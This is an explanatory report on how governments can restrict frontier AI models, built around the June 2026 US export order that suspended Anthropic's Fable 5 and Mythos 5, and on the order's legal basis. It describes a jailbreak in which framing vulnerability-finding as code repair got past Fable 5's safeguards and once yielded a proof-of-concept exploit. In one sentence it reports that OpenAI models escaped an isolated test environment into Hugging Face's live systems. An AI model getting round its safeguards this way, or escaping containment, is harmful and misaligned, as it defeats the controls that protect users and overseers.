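# Government bans on frontier AI models and their reversal: what leverage states hold over private developers

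## How a private AI model reaches its users, and where a government can intervene

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such models write software, work through scientific problems and operate computers. A small number of private companies in the United States and China produce the most capable ones. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides how to release it. Governments buy from developers, press them to change their plans, test their models and sometimes keep a model from the public. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both from all users, and Fable 5, the more widely used of the two, returned on July 1.

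A lever is any means by which a government can change what a developer builds or releases. A lever's power depends largely on how far the model has moved from development toward its users, because different people control the model at each step.

### From chips to users

The first step is hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and chip-printing machines those factories need. Most of the chips end up with large cloud companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some developers are part of these companies, such as Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI presumes mostly uses its parent's chips.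 Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon, which is also one of its major investors. A government with authority over a chipmaker or cloud company therefore has some indirect leverage over the developers that depend on it.

The developer controls the next stage, training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process that data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the model whenever it makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

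Training produces a file of weights, the numbers a model learns. A formula that predicts the price of a flat from its floor area has one such number, the price per square metre. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Before release, the developer tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators. In the United States, these include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that building, checking and the authority to stop are divided among different parties. Independent evaluators can examine a model and warn of problems, but the company decides whether to stop.

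The developer's own staff may already be using the model by then, and harm can begin at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it had believed isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A rule about public release would not have applied to this incident. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that regulators concentrate on the terms of release and pay too little attention to how a model is run and contained.

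Developers release models in two main ways. One is through an application programming interface (API), which lets users reach the model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. A shop that builds a help chatbot this way sends each customer's question to the provider and receives the answer, but never holds the model. The other is to release an open-weight model, whose weights are published so that anyone can download and run it. There are also options in between, such as giving access only to selected researchers.

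The form of release also determines which safeguards stay in place. A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks requests or answers judged dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, for example one about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Because the same weights can be released with different safeguards, a government that objects to "a model" may be objecting to the filters around it.

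A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class at once, such as a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the example of asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, a narrow jailbreak that the company believed had prompted the June order.

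### Paying, directing, restricting

A government that pays for a developer's work has a customer's influence, and it can stop paying. The United States government can go further by designating a supplier a supply-chain risk, which means finding that it endangers national security. This can bar the supplier from federal work. Such leverage is limited because developers have other sources of money. Woodward and Rogoyski put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025.

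Directing the work means deciding what a developer builds, or how. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US executive might do this through the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence. Congress may add a more specific power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill of December 2026, the SAFE AI Act, that would let CAISI hold developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

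Washington used its leverage in June by restricting release. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. A chipmaker, for example, needs a licence to sell advanced chips to China. The rule can apply even when nothing crosses a border. *What is a deemed export?*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. Passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States, for instance, may count as sending it to China, according to the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* guidance. A demonstration or a spoken briefing can count as a release, according to Boston College's *Key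 Definitions*.

The government normally writes licensing rules in public and takes comments first. An is-informed letter skips that stage and tells one company that it now needs a licence, effective immediately (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

A government can also restrict a model by asking its developer to limit the release. When the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran's objection that this slows releases but not training, so the gap widens between what the public has and what the companies have internally. The objection seems right about the direct effect, but a long enough restriction might still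 slow training indirectly, since a developer that cannot sell a model has less money for the next one.

The table shows where in the chain each lever acts. The speed for API release comes from the June 2026 case, and the other speeds are rough estimates based on how each lever works.

| Step | Lever | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Limits on chip sales; first call on new chips for chosen projects | Governments with authority over chipmakers and cloud companies | Slowly, since developers keep the chips they have | Partly: sales can resume, but chips that have spread are hard to trace |
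| Training | Contracts, voluntary or compelled; limits on what to build | The state that hosts the developer | Months or years if it needs a new law | The limit, yes; a finished model, hardly |
| Testing and internal use | Government testing; a request to delay release | The host state, with the developer's consent unless a law compels it | At once, if the developer agrees | Yes |
| Release by API | Export order, such as an is-informed letter | The Commerce Department, for US developers | Hours | Yes |
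| Release as open weights | Conditions before publication; removal from hosting sites afterwards | The host state before; mainly hosting platforms after | At once before publication; too late for copies already made | No, once the weights are public |
| Use by customers | Cancelled contracts; supply-chain-risk designation; national ban | The government as buyer; any state on its own territory | As fast as users can switch | Yes, though customers may not return |

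### Owning the model, or acting from outside

The US government built the atomic bomb itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that nuclear technology was under direct state control from the start of the Manhattan Project, and that private firms entered later under strict rules, with no right to develop weapons. In such a project, the state owns the result, decides who sees the work, and can halt it by instructing its own people.

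Frontier AI development happens mostly outside government. Companies own the weights and hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do. Barnett warns that without reporting requirements, a developer could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* nevertheless expects governments to end up with the same authority over strategic uses of the technology, whoever invented it. That seems likely for weapons systems. It is harder to see how it would work for a commercial product with hundreds of millions of users, where the same ability to find software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Separating strategic from ordinary use then depends on classifiers and customer lists that the developer runs.

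Intermediate arrangements exist only as proposals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, a separate government project and a public-private partnership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the partnership in detail: a joint project of the United States and its allies would get the newest chips first, and private developers would eventually join because they could not otherwise keep up. The proposal concedes that this would be more bureaucratic than a market and would reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* states explicitly that a government with a monopoly on the necessary computing power could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any developer.

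The United States has taken a looser approach, in which models are reviewed before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published the framework behind it. By early December, there were three bills in Congress, including the SAFE AI Act, that would write into law a power to block dangerous models.

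### Why one switch works and the other does not

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, every answer comes from servers the developer controls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that such a developer can change the filters, cut off a customer, monitor how people use the model or shut it down. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and within hours both models were unavailable. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

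The same arrangement lets the developer restore the service, with stricter filters if the government wants them, because the weights stay in place during a suspension. Training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and Barnett describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. A government that wants to stop everyone, including the developer, from using a model therefore needs much more than an order to cut off customers.

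Access to a model can't be switched off centrally once its weights are published. Barnett puts the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, so a government trying to find running copies would have far more places to search. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't force users to adopt a repaired version, since they can keep the old one and strip out its safeguards.

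*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and the businesses that build on a model as the main remaining points of control after an open-weight model is published. They can check users' identities and monitor use. Export law offers little help at this point, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* places published information and software outside the regulations, except for some encryption code. A state that wants to stop an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication. Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, gives the state more time to decide, but the last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release.

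Theft would put a closed model in a similar position, because an order to the developer would not bind whoever holds the stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Hosting the developer, or only its users

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which rely on them to varying degrees. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. A producer state can give orders directly to an AI company, and those orders can affect the company's users around the world. In June, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning, and most had no claim under their contracts.

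A state that hosts only a model's users can ban the model on its territory, decline to buy it, or set conditions for selling it there. If the state's market is large, the developer may adapt the product to keep selling there. But the state cannot make the developer keep serving its citizens, and it has no direct control over what the developer trains next.

Open weights give dependent states somewhat more control. A state that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines, whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. It still relies on the producer for the next version, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict future releases by its own companies. They compare this dependence to satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States might deny access to its GPS signal led Europe to pay for a rival system, Galileo. Few states could do the same with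 frontier AI, because the cost of training frontier models grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold every year.

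## The June 2026 suspension and restoration of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two models Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 succeeded Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had introduced in April. Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and combine several into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general sale and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations looked for and repaired flaws in their own systems before attackers could use them.

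As Glasswing grew, officials became uneasy about who was in it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms, then added about 40 more US companies in consultation with security agencies. The administration next approved another 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The administration suspected one new member, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China, and Anthropic cut it off at the government's request. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom says the suspicion is baseless. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

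### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both new models on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went on general sale, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The later dispute depended on how Fable 5's safeguard classifiers sort requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scale from harmless requests to clearly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). In between is ambiguous work, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers do. Anthropic set the classifiers to block dangerous and ambiguous requests, along with a band of requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that reaches only into the margin gets an answer the classifiers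 were meant to block, but one of little use to an attacker.

A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the upcoming release several times and that officials did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic reported that US and British government testers, private firms and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours probing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

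Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Its researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found a way to bypass its safeguards and get security-related answers, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

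At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company had no warning of a national security concern until a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, but 90 minutes is hardly enough time to train and test a new classifier. The deadline passed with both models still running. Nearly three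 hours later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, effective immediately. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any foreign person anywhere. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the requirement in full. Under the deemed-export rule, it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer on a work visa in New York.

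Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were American. A payment card or an internet address suggests where a person is but doesn't prove citizenship. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter also threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic would certainly have made some mistakes with a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

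Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since an outage that affects American customers creates more pressure in Washington than one abroad. But the company's own explanation is enough to account for what it did on the evening of June 12. It had no list of verified American customers then, though it might have been able to build one over several weeks.

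The order applied inside Anthropic too, where many foreign-born staff needed the models for their work, according to Axios.

The government also lost some of its own access. The NSA's red teams, which test defences by attacking them, could no longer use Mythos because their authority to do so came through Glasswing, an official told The Economist (cited in Defense One, 2026). South Korean agencies and companies that had only just joined the programme also lost access, according to *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026). The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, but Trump refused.

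### What the Amazon researchers found, and how serious it was

Lutnick's letter cited powers over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It did not mention cybersecurity or explain what Anthropic would have to change. Public knowledge of the Amazon report comes mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request.

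In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers worked with open-source programs that had publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in the code but helped when the researchers presented the task as repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

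Anthropic's first statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The company reported this in its June 30 account. Security teams use such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair has fixed it, but attackers can also use it to plan an attack.

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the government's side in a post on X on June 13, which is summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly"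 after he declined. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it was in no position to call a way of operating that weapon minor. He described his account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government.

Concern about China may have been a second motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim rests on a single unnamed source, who did not establish which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The Amazon finding was about Fable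 5's safeguards, and the vetted users of Mythos 5 already had most of what those safeguards were meant to block.

In response, Anthropic gave the tasks from the Amazon report to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It tried the one proof of concept on eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small and cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and exposed nothing specific to Mythos.

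These results are good evidence that the technique gave attackers nothing new. They don't fully address the government's concern about what else might lie behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they did not reach Mythos's level. On this view, a limited bypass of Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same bypass in a weaker model, because someone may find a way to extend it.

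But this argument would apply to any narrow jailbreak of any model at this level, and every frontier model has narrow jailbreaks. A government that followed it consistently could not allow Fable 5 or any equally capable successor to be sold. The argument also needs some evidence that the jailbreak could be broadened. Thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and nothing known about the Amazon report suggests that its researchers came near one. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Based on public information, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument.

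Anthropic handled the dispute less well. It called the finding minor on the day of the order but did not publish its full comparison with other models until 18 days later. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have averted the order, and complained of a "lack of seriousness". Choosing Moussouris as outside reviewer made matters worse, since officials cast her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

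### What defenders said they lost

Over the weekend Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of June 14, including security executives and researchers at Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. By June 16, nearly 150 had signed.

The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their claim that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could reproduce the behaviour that Amazon had flagged. They also complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The two claims seem to conflict, because defenders can use other models if those do the same work, and if Fable 5 is clearly better, it is better for attackers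 too.

Stamos's comments suggest how the signatories would reconcile them. The ability Amazon had found, writing a proof of concept for a flaw, was common among models. Only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into a fully autonomous attack. Nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux, the operating system behind most of the world's servers, and ask it for every security bug. But a defender with a particular program to repair could still benefit from a model that writes better repairs. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the classifiers continuing to block the other uses, and the government doubted that they would.

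Glasswing members lost the most capable tool for finding flaws in their own systems while they were, as Stamos put it, in a race to fix those flaws before others used them. Companies outside Glasswing lost a model that could repair code and write tests for the repair. Some researchers worried more about the precedent. A developer that can lose its main product because it helps find flaws may remove that ability from its next model, and defenders would then lose it permanently.

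The letter is good evidence of professional opinion about the value of the tools. It is weaker evidence about the Amazon report itself, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and the others had signed without seeing it. Not everyone in the field sided with Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

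The damage from the 18-day gap is hard to estimate. Defenders still had Opus 4.8 and other developers' models, and a flaw that goes unrepaired for two more weeks does harm only if an attacker finds it in that time.

### Restoration in two steps

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Sacks had written that the problem should be easy to resolve, but by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts saying that officials wanted guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such guardrails. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

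The first step came on June 26, when a new letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous of the two models, and Fable 5 remained blocked. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

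This order of events makes more sense if the government was worried about who could use the models than if it was worried about what they could do. Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers whom the government could check one by one. The letter also cleared each listed organisation's foreign staff, which removed the problem of nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 was for anyone with an account, so the government had to be satisfied with its safeguards.

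On June 30 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick's public statement that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to the evening of June 12 | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
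| Evening of June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The general public | The approved institutions, with more partners to follow in coordination with the government |

### The new classifier and its price

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained, in consultation with the government, to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

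The 99% figure for Fable 5 applies to only one jailbreak technique, and Anthropic still holds that no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during coding and debugging. The Amazon technique resembled routine repair work, so a filter that catches it will also catch people who are only repairing code. Someone who asks Fable 5 to find out why a payment program keeps crashing may now get the answer from the weaker model. Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for these false alarms, so readers cannot weigh them against the added protection. Even a small rate would matter, because harmless coding requests vastly outnumber attacks. If a filter wrongly stopped one request in 200, a company whose programmers send 10,000 requests a day would have 50 of them diverted.

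Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The first prediction looks too strong, since the new classifier does block the technique, but the second held up. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that debugging is the daily work of defence and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, which would spare them the filter. This inequality is a real problem, because large firms on the approved list get the model with fewer restrictions, while a small hospital or town council gets a version in which security work is sometimes routed to an older model. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms.

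The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

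Lutnick's final letter described Anthropic's commitments more briefly. According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, the company would look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and inform it of malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is so broad that the department could use it to justify almost any new restriction.

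### What the order obtained that a request would not have

Officials had tried requests before the order, which allows a rough comparison. When they asked Anthropic to remove the South Korean carrier from Glasswing, the company did so quickly and lost one customer. It refused their request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, which would have meant giving up its newest product and accepting a standard it thought no developer could meet. The order then brought about the withdrawal in about five hours, which is the clearest result it achieved that a request had not.

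The new classifier is harder to attribute to the order. Anthropic updates its classifiers as it learns of new techniques, and it would probably have responded to the Amazon report anyway. But it considered the finding harmless, and it had designed the safety margin expecting some requests to slip into it. Without the order, it seems unlikely that the company would have annoyed paying programmers to close a gap it thought unimportant. The order therefore probably produced a stricter filter than Anthropic would have built by itself. The security gain was small because at least eight other models could produce the same proof of concept.

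Anthropic might have made most of the promises without an order. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and US officials had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But the order made it harder for Anthropic to hold out, because the company had recently filed to sell its shares to the public and every day offline gave customers and investors a reason to look elsewhere. This pressure probably made its offers larger and faster, particularly the offer of computing power for government research.

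A slower and narrower request might have achieved much of this with less disruption. The administration could have asked Anthropic to suspend only Fable 5 for a week or two while it built a classifier, and left Mythos 5 with the partners using it for defence. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have agreed, because the only deadline it is known to have received was 90 minutes. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Such a review would have taken time, but it might well have revealed that the NSA's own access depended on Glasswing.

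The order also left the government with more say over Mythos 5 than the final letter required. After June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone, but it continued to coordinate with officials on which of its remaining Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, would regain access.

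## Whether access to an AI model is an export

Lutnick's order rested on the claim that a company exports an AI model when it lets a foreigner use the model over the internet. The Commerce Department had never made this claim before, and most of the lawyers who wrote about the order in June doubted it. No court has ruled on it, because the government lifted the order first.

### How a company comes to need a licence

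Three departments control exports from the United States. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Commerce gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

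These rules cover almost everything made in the United States, but most items can go to most places without a licence. An item usually needs a licence because it is on the Commerce Control List, which names sensitive items such as advanced chips. The requirement can also depend on who will use the item. For example, an ordinary office computer can go to a school in France without a licence, but sending the same computer to Russian military intelligence requires one.

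The list had no entry for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so Lutnick used an is-informed letter. A company that has received one commits an offence if it goes ahead without a licence, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how Commerce has used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a general rule. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

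Commerce can impose a licence requirement this way more easily than it can grant a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter, according to July testimony by BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, reported by S&P Global. The rule Lutnick cited also requires BIS to presume that it will refuse any application. An applicant must disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. That requirement suits a manufacturer with one suspicious buyer but would be hard to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users. In the end, Lutnick removed the licence requirement instead of granting a licence.

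The June order covered both ordinary exports, in which something leaves the country, and deemed exports to foreign persons inside it. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. The legal question is therefore whether Anthropic sent the model out of the country when the customer is in Paris, and whether it released the model's technology when the user is a French engineer in New York.

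### The power over emerging technology

One of the two powers Lutnick relied on allows Commerce to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The wording of this power supports the order in two ways. Congress allowed interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does. Congress also did not limit which countries a control can cover, so a worldwide rule is possible in principle.

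But the power covers only technology that the government has already identified as emerging or foundational. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817, the President leads the identification process, which includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. The process must also include a public comment period.

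There is no sign that the government did this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days when the letter arrived. It might reply that it identified AI as a whole much earlier. Cremean notes that the United States had flagged AI as a high-risk emerging technology but was slow to write controls for it. If flagging the whole field were enough, though, Commerce could use a private letter to stop the export of almost any AI product. The government might also argue that "interim" means it can act first and complete the process later, which would be useful in an emergency. But the statute applies even interim controls to technology already "identified".

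When Commerce decides how strict a control should be, it must consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The June order made no such distinctions, so Anthropic needed a licence whether the user was a Canadian programmer or a Russian intelligence officer.

### The power over military intelligence

The second power comes from a rule BIS introduced in 2021, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. The rule lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. It names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and covers a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

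Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it says that using those grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented.

The government could defend the order's worldwide scope by pointing to diversion, which is a good reason to check identities or look for suspicious use but a weaker reason to exclude every honest foreigner. A Russian intelligence officer, whom the rule covers anywhere in the world, could open an account in Lisbon under a false name. Anthropic cannot reliably tell that account from a real Portuguese customer's, so an order limited to Russia would miss it. But the same officer could pretend to be American, and the order did not require a licence for Americans.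 If diversion were enough to justify the worldwide scope, the limit to "specific exports" would restrict very little.

Therefore, neither power supports the whole order. The emerging-technology power could apply worldwide, but only after a process the government seems to have skipped. The military-intelligence power doesn't require that process, but it applies only to a short list of countries.

### Weights and answers

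Both powers also apply only if something the regulations cover is exported or transferred inside another country. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent a copy of the weights to a data centre in Singapore, it would be exporting the model in the ordinary sense. But its customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to fix the problem that worried the government.

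The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the export control list and limited chip exports country by country. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Legal commentators disagree about whether the administration rescinded the rule or, as Mayer Brown says, adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Commerce did not rely on the rule for its June 2026 order, which went further than the rule because the rule applied to weights and not to use of the finished model.

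The model's answers are a harder case. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as instructions for building controlled hacking tools, could meet this definition. Anthropic clearly sends the model's answers to users, so there would be no dispute about whether a release took place.

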